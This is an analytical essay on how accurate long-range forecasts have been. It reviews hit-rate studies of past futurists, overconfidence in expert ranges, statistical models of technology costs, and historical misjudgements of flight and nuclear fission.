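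Open Philanthropy commissioned the 2018 study to find out whether this held outside technology. Mullins's team took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents, most of them published between the 1960s and 1990. The team established the outcomes of 435 forecasts, and 152 of these (35%) were successes. The horizon made almost no difference this time. The hit rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that.

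Under the 30% rule, a ten-year forecast can miss by three years and still count as a success, while a 30-year forecast can miss by nine. Errors could triple without lowering the hit rate, so a steady hit rate doesn't show that 30-year forecasts are as accurate as ten-year ones. The rule can't fully explain the steady rate, though, because Fye and colleagues used it too and still found a steep drop. The choice of documents probably matters as well.

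Success rates differed more clearly by subject. Forecasts about population succeeded 41% of the time, those about technology 37%, and those about the economy only 19%. The economy was the only field with a statistically significant difference from the others.

Mullins's most quoted result is that forecasts from quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48% of the time, and forecasts from expert panels 16%. But all except one of the 61 expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study, so this is a comparison between that study and the other documents. Gordon and Helmer's panels made forecasts about automation, space and personality-changing drugs, while one of the trend documents was a United Nations projection of urban and rural population. Success rates also varied widely among documents that used the same method. Those based on quantitative trends ranged from 20% for a UN report on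 agriculture to 68% for a NASA report on space.

### The Delphi method

Gordon and Helmer's study was an early large trial of the Delphi method, which RAND researchers had developed in the 1950s. Panellists answer repeated rounds of questions separately, which is supposed to stop the most senior or most talkative person from deciding the result. The method spread widely, and Japan's government has used it since the early 1970s to ask thousands of scientists when they expect particular advances.

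Of the 61 forecasts from the 1964 study that Mullins could check, 11 (18%) were successes. A smaller Delphi exercise, a 1981 panel on mental health care described by Kott and Perconti, did much better. It predicted that nine of 18 possible developments would happen within 30 years and the other nine would not, and 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so this is decent but thin evidence of skill. The panel also had an easier task than Gordon and Helmer's, since it only had to predict whether each development would happen within 30 years, not in which year.

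Mullins concludes that every method, including expert panels, beats an uninformed guess. The figures don't support this for the panels. Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, by imagining forecast dates and outcomes scattered over a 59-year period. With outliers removed, the panels succeeded 17% of the time. The statistical test checked only whether a method was clearly worse than guessing, and although 17% was not low enough to show that, it doesn't follow that the panels were better. The trend methods, models and scenarios did beat 21%, but Muehlhauser doesn't find the study's model of random guessing convincing.

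### Weapons for 2020

The highest hit rate is for forecasts about ground warfare. Kott and Perconti, two senior scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 of them from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel. Most were about 2020 and a few about 2025. Ten Army scientists graded them by 2018, with partial credit for forecasts that were partly right. The average score was 0.76.

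| Forecasts | Graded by | Horizon | Standard for a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Albright | 33 years | Experts' average grade of 2 or better | About 45% |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 (32 forecasts) | Mullins | 10 years or more | Within 30% of the horizon | 38% |
| Gordon and Helmer, 1964 | Mullins | 10 years or more | Within 30% of the horizon | 18% |
| All 16 documents | Mullins | 10 years or more | Within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
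| Technology forecasts | Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Military technology, 1990s | Kott and Perconti | 20–30 years | A tested prototype, or something on sale or in trial use | 76% |

Kott and Perconti's lenient standard explains part of the difference between 14% and 76%. They counted a technology as available if anyone in any developed country had built and tested a complete system, even if no army had adopted it. They also accepted any arrival before the deadline, whereas Fye and colleagues marked a forecast wrong if the event came much too early. Kott and Perconti had a sensible reason not to require adoption, since armies often wait for a war before buying new equipment, but this meant forecasters only had to foresee that someone would get the technology to work.

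They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so a claim that a technology might be possible given enough progress became a statement that it would exist. This could have lowered the forecasters' score, which makes the high score somewhat more impressive. A more generous figure of 89% deserves less weight. It is the share of forecasts that pointed to areas where research had advanced and was still funded, and an idea can be funded for decades without working.

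As in Albright's grading, forecasts about information technology were more accurate than the others. Those about sensors, communications, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Direct-fire weapons scored lowest, at 0.50. That category included a forecast that aircraft would carry powerful lasers and another that no ground or air vehicle would, and a similar pair about electromagnetic guns. At most one forecast in each pair can be fully right, so some of the low score reflects disagreement among the forecasters. But the gap between information technology and the rest is too large for this disagreement to explain. Of the 38 information forecasts, 36 were at least half right, compared with 30 of the other 43.

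### Karnofsky and Luu

When Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, argued that AI might make this century the most important in history, readers often replied that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future. To test this, he asked the research firm Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "big three" of mid-century science fiction. He chose them because they were famous for entertaining readers, so nobody could say he had picked them for being right. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The last column below is a recalculation that counts every ambiguous case as a miss.

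| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Hit rate if those are misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov, the forecaster who impressed Karnofsky most, correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would study documents and read books on their phone screens, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Arb's graders rated each prediction's difficulty by how far it departed from what people at the time expected. Asimov got 10 of his 21 difficult predictions right, and Heinlein got 1 of 17.

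Luu, a software engineer and blogger, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and reached a much harsher verdict. He gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil an accuracy score of 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. He couldn't score several others because their predictions were too vague or too far in the future.

The two men mostly graded different people. Kurzweil is the only futurist both discuss, so much of the gap could exist even if they agreed on every individual prediction. They also disagree about individual predictions. Luu reads predictions literally, counts a near miss as a miss, and refuses to score a statement that something "may well" happen. He found such statements among the predictions Arb marked as right, along with an Asimov passage on computers in professional sport that is mostly questions. Counting every ambiguous case as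 a miss still leaves the novelists at 28 to 40%, as the table shows. Luu would also drop some of Arb's hits or mark them wrong, which would change the novelists' scores by an unknown amount.

Assessments of Kurzweil's record vary widely. One of his business partners put his accuracy at 86%, citing a list on Wikipedia. Luu went through that list and judged 4 of 59 predictions correct. Karnofsky relied on two gradings by volunteers, one covering 105 predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. Karnofsky reported that "false" and "weakly false" answers outnumbered "true" and "weakly true" ones by almost three to one, and called Kurzweil's record somewhere between mediocre and fine.

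Luu objected that Karnofsky had pooled votes from people who each graded a different selection of predictions. Averaging the votes on each prediction instead, only 3 of the 105 round to "true". *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to his essay, shows that this count depends on the kind of average. Six predictions count as true by the median vote, and 14 by the most common vote. One of the 14 was that hearing implants would be "very effective" and "widely used", which many graders marked false. The graders probably disagreed more about what those two phrases meant than about the implants.

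Software may reduce the work of grading predictions, but it won't settle what a prediction meant. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an OpenAI model grade predictions from one Asimov article. The model gave the same score as Arb on 7 of 10 matched predictions and generally gave lower scores on the rest. This agreement was not fully independent, because Spicer had adjusted the model's instructions to bring its scores closer to Arb's.

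Luu didn't deduct points when a prediction came true for the wrong reasons, and says his scores would be even lower if he had, but the reasons affect what he concludes from a correct prediction. Kurzweil believed that technological progress keeps speeding up, and in 2001 he wrongly predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. His correct predictions were less bold, such as the absence of a huge economic collapse, which anyone could have predicted without his theory. Karnofsky's difficulty ratings partly address this problem by separating bold correct predictions from safe ones, but a bold prediction can still come true for a reason its author never thought of.

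The forecasters Luu admires, including the programmer Steve Yegge and the executives who ran Microsoft in the 1990s, knew their subjects in detail. Yegge scored about 50% on nine predictions from 2004, or between 78% and 89% if being right about the general direction is enough. But Luu admits that he picked these people from memory because he knew they had done well, and most of Yegge's predictions looked only five to ten years ahead. Their records are therefore weak evidence that deep knowledge makes long-range forecasts accurate.

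The dispute matters for AI timelines because Karnofsky argues that recent AI forecasts would deserve attention even if they were no better than Asimov's. He also argues that they involve far more work than Asimov's casual guesses, with stated probabilities and forecasters trained in calibration. Luu replies that probabilities help only if they come from understanding the subject. He points to a model for forecasting AI whose answer depends heavily on the future price of computing, which someone without deep expertise in computer hardware had to estimate. One commenter, who was married to the model's author, thought Luu exaggerated this dependence, since the price has to change about ten-million-fold to move the model's probability from 34% to 78%.

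Karnofsky's modest claim that people with no special method made surprising predictions thirty or more years ahead, and that a fair number came true, still holds. It is less clear how that helps someone judge a particular forecast. A reader in the 1960s choosing between Asimov's predictions and Heinlein's, for example, had no hit rates to compare.

### Too early or too late

Mullins found that, for events that happened, long-range forecasts were about equally likely to be too early and too late. Events that never happened have no date to compare with the forecast, and only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis had such a date. For example, Gordon and Helmer's panels expected a permanent Moon base by 1984. By 2018 that forecast was at least 34 years too early, but it can't be included in the average because there was still no base.

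The effect is strongest for the expert panels. Nineteen of the events they forecast happened, on average about six years earlier than predicted. The other 39 forecasts in that group had no date at which they came true, so the average leaves them out. This makes the panels look cautious, even though they were often too hopeful about the things that didn't arrive.

The evidence on individual fields is rougher because Mullins broke down timing errors only by method. Forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s mostly expected too much of space travel, transport and nuclear power. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983, and in 1960 he imagined fusion-powered factories extracting metals from seawater, perhaps before the century ended. Kay thinks people expected too little of electronics. A generation later, Kurzweil expected too much, assuming that the rapid improvement he had seen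 in computers would continue and spread to medicine and much else. In 2005 he wrote that computers would disappear into glasses and clothing by the end of the decade. The record therefore doesn't justify moving every technology forecast later or every computing forecast earlier.

### What hit rates can't show

Safe predictions inflate a hit rate. Mullins's collection, for example, included a prediction that most people would still live in Asia in 2000. When Luu wrote, the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled public bets. Luu attributes this to Caplan's habit of waiting for someone to make a rash claim and betting against it. That takes good judgement, but it would not have led Caplan to predict the internet. Karnofsky's difficulty ratings are the closest thing to a baseline in these studies, but the raters already knew the outcomes.

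The predictions that can be graded are also an unrepresentative sample. Open Philanthropy chose Mullins's documents for their rigour and relevance, and 43% of the usable forecasts then dropped out because the team lacked the time or records to check them. Arb found about a third of its three authors' non-fiction. Kott and Perconti left out anything too vague or too secret to grade. It is hard to say which way this selection biases the results. Vague forecasts may be worse than precise ones, but an author who commits to a precise date also has more ways to be wrong.

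These hit rates don't count developments the forecasters failed to mention, so a forecaster could get every item on a list right and still miss the most important invention of the period. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, because an army can suffer as much from a weapon nobody foresaw as from spending money on one that never worked.

You can't judge calibration from a hit rate unless the forecasters said how sure they were. Suppose one person gives each of ten inventions a 20% chance, and two of them appear. Another says ten inventions are certain, and five appear. The second person has the higher hit rate, 50% against 20%, but is much worse calibrated.

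## Expert ranges compared with later measurements and simple models

Overconfidence is easier to measure when forecasters give a range and say how sure they are of it. An engineer might say there is a 90% chance that a battery will cost between $80 and $120 in ten years. One miss proves little, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges miss one time in ten. But if only 50 of a hundred such ranges contain the true value, the ranges were too narrow. Soll, Palley and colleagues write in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (2023) that people's 90% ranges contain the truth as little as half the time.

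A short calculation shows how much wider the ranges should have been. Suppose the forecaster's errors follow a bell curve centred on the middle of the range. Then

widening factor = z(stated) / z(actual)

where z(p) is how many standard deviations you have to go either side of the centre to take in a share p of the curve. For 90% it is 1.64, and for 50% it is 0.67. Dividing one by the other gives about 2.4, so the engineer should have said $51 to $149. If very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows, the factor is higher. For one moderately fat-tailed curve (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) it is 3.1.

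Widening the ranges helps most when the true values fall above and below them about equally often. If the true cost keeps falling below the ranges, forecasters should also lower their estimates.

### Physicists and economists

Physicists publish an uncertainty with each measured value of a physical constant. They can estimate random scatter by repeating the measurement, but they have to use judgement to allow for systematic errors, such as a faulty instrument that pushes every reading the same way. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, reviewed past measurements and recommended values and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors.

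The blog Overcoming Bias reports that, of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% had a 98% range that missed the true value, when only 2% should have. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, 7% to 57% missed, with a median of 14%. By the calculation above, the particle ranges should have been 1.3 times as wide, the median set's 1.6 times and the worst set's about four times.

These physicists weren't forecasting anything. The constants stayed the same while the measurements improved, so an unpredictable future can't explain the errors.

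In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, economists assign probabilities to ranges of possible results, such as GDP growing by 1 to 2% or by 2 to 3%. Campbell and Moore's *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* analysed 16,559 of these forecasts, going back to 1968. According to The Irish Times (2024), the economists were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right two-thirds of the time.

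According to a summary of the study, *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, 2024), the economists showed little optimistic bias. Their main fault was therefore overconfidence, whichever way the economy went. If we treat their favoured results as ranges centred on their best guesses, which is only roughly true, the ranges should have been about 2.5 times as wide.

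*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), by the New York Fed economist Marco Del Negro and his co-authors, finds less overconfidence in the same survey. It compares the squared errors of growth and inflation forecasts from 1982 to 2022 with the variance implied by each economist's probabilities. The ratio should be one if the economists judged their uncertainty correctly. For forecasts one to two years ahead, it was between two and four, so typical errors were 1.4 to 2 times as large as the economists expected. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio was below one, so the economists were, if anything, too cautious.

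This short-range caution is hard to reconcile with Campbell and Moore's averages. The two analyses measure confidence differently, and Del Negro says that at long horizons the result depends heavily on how the economists' probabilities are turned into a smooth curve. His estimates are also imprecise, and for inflation the margin of error always includes a ratio of one. Overconfidence appears in both analyses, but in the New York Fed's it appears only at horizons of about a year or more.

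Experts on epidemics also gave ranges that were too narrow when forecasting an unfamiliar event. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* found that fewer than half of the outcomes fell within the experts' 75% ranges.

| Who gave the ranges | Stated confidence | Share containing the true value | How much wider they should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in laboratory studies | 90% | As low as 50% | Up to 2.4 times |
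| Physicists, particle properties | 98% | 93% | 1.3 times |
| Physicists, median of seven other sets | 98% | 86% | 1.6 times |
| US economists | 53% | 23% | About 2.5 times |
| Experts on COVID-19 | 75% | Under 50% | More than 1.7 times |

Comparing forecasters' ranges can sometimes reveal overconfidence before anyone knows the outcome. In 2025 the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini reviewed the 90% ranges that his readers had given for various AI outcomes. On some questions, the ranges were so far apart that most of them had to be wrong. If ten people give ranges that don't overlap, at most one can contain the true value, so at least nine must miss. Carlini's readers were not a panel of experts, and a few questions with widely divided answers aren't enough to estimate an overall error rate.

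### Energy costs

Overconfident experts could still forecast better than the alternatives. Researchers can test this by running a simple statistical model on the data available when the experts made their forecasts and seeing whether it beats them.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks forecasts from experts and models against actual costs in 2019, for the six energy technologies where this was possible. The experts' forecasts came from expert elicitations, which are structured procedures for getting probabilities or ranges from specialists. The model forecasts were made from several past years using four models, each based on one of two rules. Under Wright's law, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. Under Moore's law, in the general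 form used here, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

The models' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer to the 2019 cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC. But both the experts' and the models' medians were too high for five of the six. Meng and colleagues attribute the faster-than-forecast fall in costs to changes across the whole energy sector, driven by government policies and by social and market forces.

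The comparison has several limits. Its longest horizon was ten years, shorter than that of most long-range forecasts. All six technologies come from one sector and one period, so a single wave of subsidies could have made every forecast too high. The researchers chose the models after the costs were known, which may have helped the models a little, although each forecast used only earlier data. Dr Meng herself warns against concluding that models usually beat experts.

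Batteries are a more extreme case. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts relevant to electric trucks. A curve fitted to these forecasts shows battery packs reaching about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but they reached that price in 2024.

The same paper recommends Wright's law instead. Battery costs have fallen by 28% for each doubling of total production, and production has grown by 60% a year. The paper forecasts a cost of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. But falling from $100 to $27 takes only four doublings, or about six years at 60% growth. The forecast therefore only makes sense if growth slows a great deal well before 2050, and someone has to judge when that will happen. Using a model still leaves room for errors that its fit to past data doesn't reveal.

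*Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic. But experts have also overestimated progress. Farmer and Lafond (2015) point out in *How predictable is technological progress?* that forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

### How uncertainty grows with the horizon

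Farmer and Lafond wanted a forecast that would come with an honest range. They took the general form of Moore's law and added random noise. Each year, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by

μ + n

where μ is the technology's average yearly change and n is a random shock. Using logarithms means that equal changes stand for equal percentages. The shocks are permanent, so a price rise caused by a shortage this year raises the starting point for every later year. To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond estimate μ from the last m yearly changes and assume the trend will continue. In effect they draw a straight line through the first and last points of the record.

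The expected squared error of this forecast, measured in units of the technology's own yearly variance, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the brackets comes from the shocks, which accumulate each year. If the trend were known exactly, they would be the only source of error, and the typical error would grow with the square root of the horizon, so a 20-year forecast would be twice as uncertain as a five-year one.

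The τ²/m term comes from not knowing the trend. If you think costs are falling by 10% a year and the true rate is 9%, the error is small next year but accumulates over twenty. A longer record makes this term smaller because m is larger. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. At longer horizons, uncertainty about the trend contributes more error than the shocks do. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the typical error with 16 yearly changes to learn from is about half the error with five.

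A forecaster with a short record also has to guess how large the shocks usually are, and the fraction at the front accounts for this added uncertainty. It doubles the expected squared error when the record has five yearly changes, and hardly matters when it has 30.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from different points in the past and comparing them with the actual costs. They had cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From each starting point, they used six years of data to forecast costs for every later year they could, up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts in total. The errors grew with the forecast horizon at about the rate the formula predicted.

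But the formula's ranges were also too narrow. Squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted, so the ranges should have been about 1.4 times as wide. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks tend to come in runs, with a good year often followed by another, and they added a term for this, θ. The average of the estimates for individual technologies was only 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors they had observed. They instead set θ at 0.63 to match those errors, which is partly why the corrected formula fits well.

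The test was also somewhat easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether its costs had clearly fallen, and they dropped the 13 technologies whose costs had not. One of these was nuclear power, whose costs had mostly risen, but a forecaster in 1960 couldn't have known to leave it out.

They then applied the corrected formula to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year since 1980. The ranges below follow from that formula and their solar figures.

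| Year | Years ahead | Median price per watt | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | $0.74 | $0.58 to $0.95 |
| 2018 | 5 | $0.50 | $0.23 to $1.08 |
| 2023 | 10 | $0.30 | $0.09 to $1.00 |
| 2030 | 17 | $0.15 | $0.03 to $0.82 |

Farmer and Lafond's forecast draws on 33 years of fairly steady progress in solar panels, yet the top of its price range for 2030 is 30 times the bottom, and it gives a 5% chance that panels will be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. They noted that individual experts' ranges for the cost of solar electricity looked narrow by comparison. Meng and colleagues also found that experts' ranges for 2030 costs were generally narrower than the models'.

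Technologies that improve quickly also tend to improve less predictably. A transistor's cost fell by about 0.50 a year on the logarithmic scale, with typical yearly shocks of 0.24. For American milk, both numbers were 0.02. DNA sequencing improved fastest of all, at 0.84 a year, with typical shocks almost as large as that average. Farmer and Lafond suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid change amplifies fluctuations. A forecast range wide enough for milk would be far too narrow for transistors, even as a percentage of the price.

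Using both Moore's law and Wright's law does little to protect a forecaster from error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that in the vast majority of cases, forecasts from the two laws were wrong in the same direction by a similar amount. Forecasters also can't reliably correct for these errors, because their direction varies. Progress in the energy technologies was faster than the models predicted, but across Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies it was slightly slower at horizons beyond about 11 years.

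Simple models are hard to beat in other fields too. For *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), Grossmann and colleagues gave teams of social scientists past data on subjects such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias, and asked for monthly forecasts over the next year. On average, the teams did no better than simple rules such as predicting the historical average or extending the past trend in a straight line. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject or used simpler models. If a social trend barely moves in a year, experts have little room to improve on a forecast of no change, so the result is weaker evidence of how well they could forecast over twenty years.

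### Forecasters who were well calibrated

Some forecasters do judge their own uncertainty accurately. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that commissioned Mullins's study of old forecasts, also scores its own staff's predictions about grants. A typical prediction might give a 70% chance that a charity will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) covers 743 predictions that staff had marked true or false.

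| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 63% |

The forecasts are well calibrated except in the last row, where only five of the eight events that staff were most sure about happened. Eight is a small sample, but a forecaster who was right 95% of the time would have less than a one in a hundred chance of getting five or fewer right. Even people who are well calibrated on ordinary questions may go wrong when they feel almost certain, and setting the ends of a 90% range requires that kind of judgement.

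The staff were much worse at discrimination, which means telling which events would happen and which wouldn't. Their Brier score was 0.217, only a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Muehlhauser suggests that people can become calibrated just by thinking about the limits of their knowledge, whereas discrimination takes research. The staff spent seconds or minutes on most of these predictions.

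These staff predictions are weak evidence about long-range forecasts. Only 13% looked four or more years ahead. Accuracy did not fall as the time horizon lengthened, but Prieto thinks staff may have avoided distant questions that looked too hard. Staff also usually scored their own predictions, so they could be generous in unclear cases, and 487 predictions were overdue for scoring.

Climate science has a much longer record. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten agreed with the warming that followed, and 14 did after they accounted for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on climate.

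The correction matters because climate projections depend on both physics and human behavior. Physics helps a lot in predicting how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but very little in predicting how much coal people will burn. The projections were more accurate on the physics than on emissions. Forecasters in fields without well-tested laws have nothing comparable to rely on, so the climate record is a poor guide to how accurate their forecasts will be.

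### Why the ranges are too narrow

Soll and colleagues think people fail to allow for their own ignorance, even when they are aware of it. They asked people to assign probabilities to the possible values of quantities such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. Those probabilities should reflect both how much commutes vary and how unsure the person is about the average. If commuting times have a standard deviation of 15 minutes and your guess at the average is typically off by 10, your probabilities should have a standard deviation of about 18 minutes (the square root of 15² + 10²).

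In three experiments, people's probabilities were about as spread out as the real quantities, which left almost no allowance for being wrong about the average. The same habit would matter more in a long-range forecast. A forecaster would allow for the shocks in Farmer and Lafond's formula but leave out the τ²/m term, the error from estimating the trend, which is the larger part of the error at long horizons.

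These were everyday questions, and experts may go wrong for other reasons. The usual explanation for ranges that are too narrow is anchoring. A person starts from a best guess, moves outwards to find the ends of the range, and stops too soon. One piece of evidence is that people's answers are better calibrated when they have to give a probability for every possible interval, including ones far from their best guess, than when they give a single range. Soll and colleagues credit this method to Haran, Moore and Morewedge, who found the improvement. The method evidently doesn't solve the problem completely, because the Survey of Professional Forecasters already uses it.

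Experts also leave out causes they haven't imagined. A physicist can't estimate the error from an equipment fault that nobody has thought of, and an engineer who knows every component of a solar panel may not think about a change in Chinese industrial policy. Detailed knowledge can make this worse. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* found that researchers were more overconfident about experiments they knew well, and generally no more accurate than trainees. The paper suggests that they focused on each experiment's details and neglected how often similar experiments fail.

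Experts also risk embarrassment if a forecast sounds absurd. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% fall in costs within ten years, even though the cost of solar power had fallen that fast. A forecaster who gives a very wide range, such as 3 to 82 cents per watt for solar panels, may be well calibrated, but a client who has to choose a power station will probably prefer a consultant who says 20 to 30. The consultant loses nothing by giving too narrow a range if the answer won't be known for 17 years.

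### What might help

In the 1980s, the decision researchers Alpert and Raiffa reported pleading with their subjects: "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" Soll and colleagues' results suggest that pleading may not be enough, because people are already aware of their ignorance but don't know how much it should widen their ranges.

Practice with feedback seems to help more. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, and they find out the next day whether it rained. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters were also well calibrated, which its organisers credited to training, teamwork and incentives. But feedback alone doesn't guarantee calibration. The economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters get regular feedback, and many have decades of experience, yet they are not well calibrated. People making 25-year forecasts would have to get their feedback from short-range questions.

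Researchers can also correct forecasts after they are made. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, developed a method that adjusts a forecaster's whole set of probabilities using a single number, and tested it on the economists' survey. Estimating that number requires forecasts whose outcomes are known. This is easy for a survey that has run since 1968, but much harder for a forecast of something that has never happened.

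Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, also start from the finding that technology experts are often seriously overconfident, and propose a new way of questioning them. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes another approach, in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design was and how much it had to be customised for each site, instead of asking them for costs. They then used past data on similar technologies to turn these ratings into a cost forecast. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the forecast ranges overlapped 83 to 100% with actual costs. This is promising, but an overlap is easier to achieve with a wide range, and success on three technologies with known outcomes doesn't guarantee that the method can predict a fourth.

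The easiest remedy for ranges that are too narrow is to average several experts' forecasts, but the result depends on the method. Suppose one expert's 90% range for a price is $10 to $20 and another's is $30 to $40. Averaging the low ends and the high ends separately gives $20 to $30, which is as narrow as either original range and lies between them. Averaging their probability distributions instead, assuming both are bell curves, gives a 90% range of roughly $11 to $39, which reflects their disagreement.

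Neither kind of averaging widens the range when the experts all agree, and neither can correct a mistake they share. The curve through the 1,100 battery forecasts was in effect an average of them, and it was still 26 years too late.

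## How slowly experts recognise breakthroughs

The experts who forecast battery prices expected progress but underestimated its speed. In some famous cases, experts thought a technology was impossible, or decades away, shortly before it arrived. People often cite these cases to argue that human-level AI could also come with little warning.

Experts can fail to foresee a breakthrough that is near, or fail to recognise one that has already happened. The evidence that they fail to foresee breakthroughs is mostly a few anecdotes, several of them misquoted. Researchers have measured the failure to recognise them in the citation records of millions of papers.

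### Flying machines

In a speech in Paris in 1908, Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. It is hard to know how seriously Wright had meant the prediction, because he was recalling a private remark seven years later, as a joke about how bad he was at prophecy. He went on building gliders after he made it.

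In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the astronomer Simon Newcomb refused to answer yes or no, though people often quote him as having proved that flight was impossible. He argued that a machine able to carry even one man would require "some new metal or some new force". Doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, which puts large machines at a disadvantage. Newcomb expected the first successful flyer to be the work of a watchmaker and to carry nothing heavier than an insect.

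Newcomb returned to the subject in an article that Today in Science History dates to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew. In his most quoted sentence, which comes from the version in his later book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he wrote that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air, and that the proof seemed to him about as complete as a physical proof can be. The book includes a photograph from August 1905, so it came out after the Wrights had flown. Newcomb allowed that the twentieth century might discover new forces that would make flight possible.

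That condition doesn't make his forecast right, because the Wrights needed no new metal or force. They used wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, while Newcomb had considered only steam and electricity. His scaling law applies only when someone enlarges the same design. He conceded this to Alexander Graham Bell, but still thought the law might be impossible to overcome. He also couldn't see how a pilot would slow down to land without falling.

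### Rutherford and Szilard

Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" at a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. How wrong he was depends on the version of his remarks. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes him as ruling it out "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". *The Times*, as quoted by Today in Science History, left out that qualification. By 13 September New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian was reporting, in *Splitting the Atom* (1933), that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. A 1939 biography has Rutherford saying that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use.

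His remark was correct about 1933. His laboratory had recently split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, and each split released about 17 million electron volts. But only about one proton in a hundred million hit its target. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experimenters put in about six million times as much energy as they got out. The blog post *Advent calendar 23* (2011) compares this to running an engine on antimatter made at the CERN laboratory.

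Rutherford also hedged. In 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity using little energy. Around 1930 he had told a British defence official that experiments on the nucleus might one day matter to the country's defence.

The physicist Leo Szilard read about the Leicester speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls waiting at a traffic light on Southampton Row and realising, as he crossed, how to get round the problem. If an element released two neutrons every time it absorbed one, those two could split two more atoms, which would release four neutrons, and so on. A large enough lump would sustain a chain reaction with no further energy from outside.

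Szilard had the right mechanism but had not found an element that would work. His 1934 patent application mentioned uranium and thorium as unstable elements, but he thought beryllium was more promising, partly because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. He couldn't interest other physicists in a systematic search. He then tried indium, which also failed, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty asking it to withdraw his patent. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium hit by neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy, which meant the uranium atoms had split. In January, Szilard cabled the Admiralty and asked it to ignore his letter.

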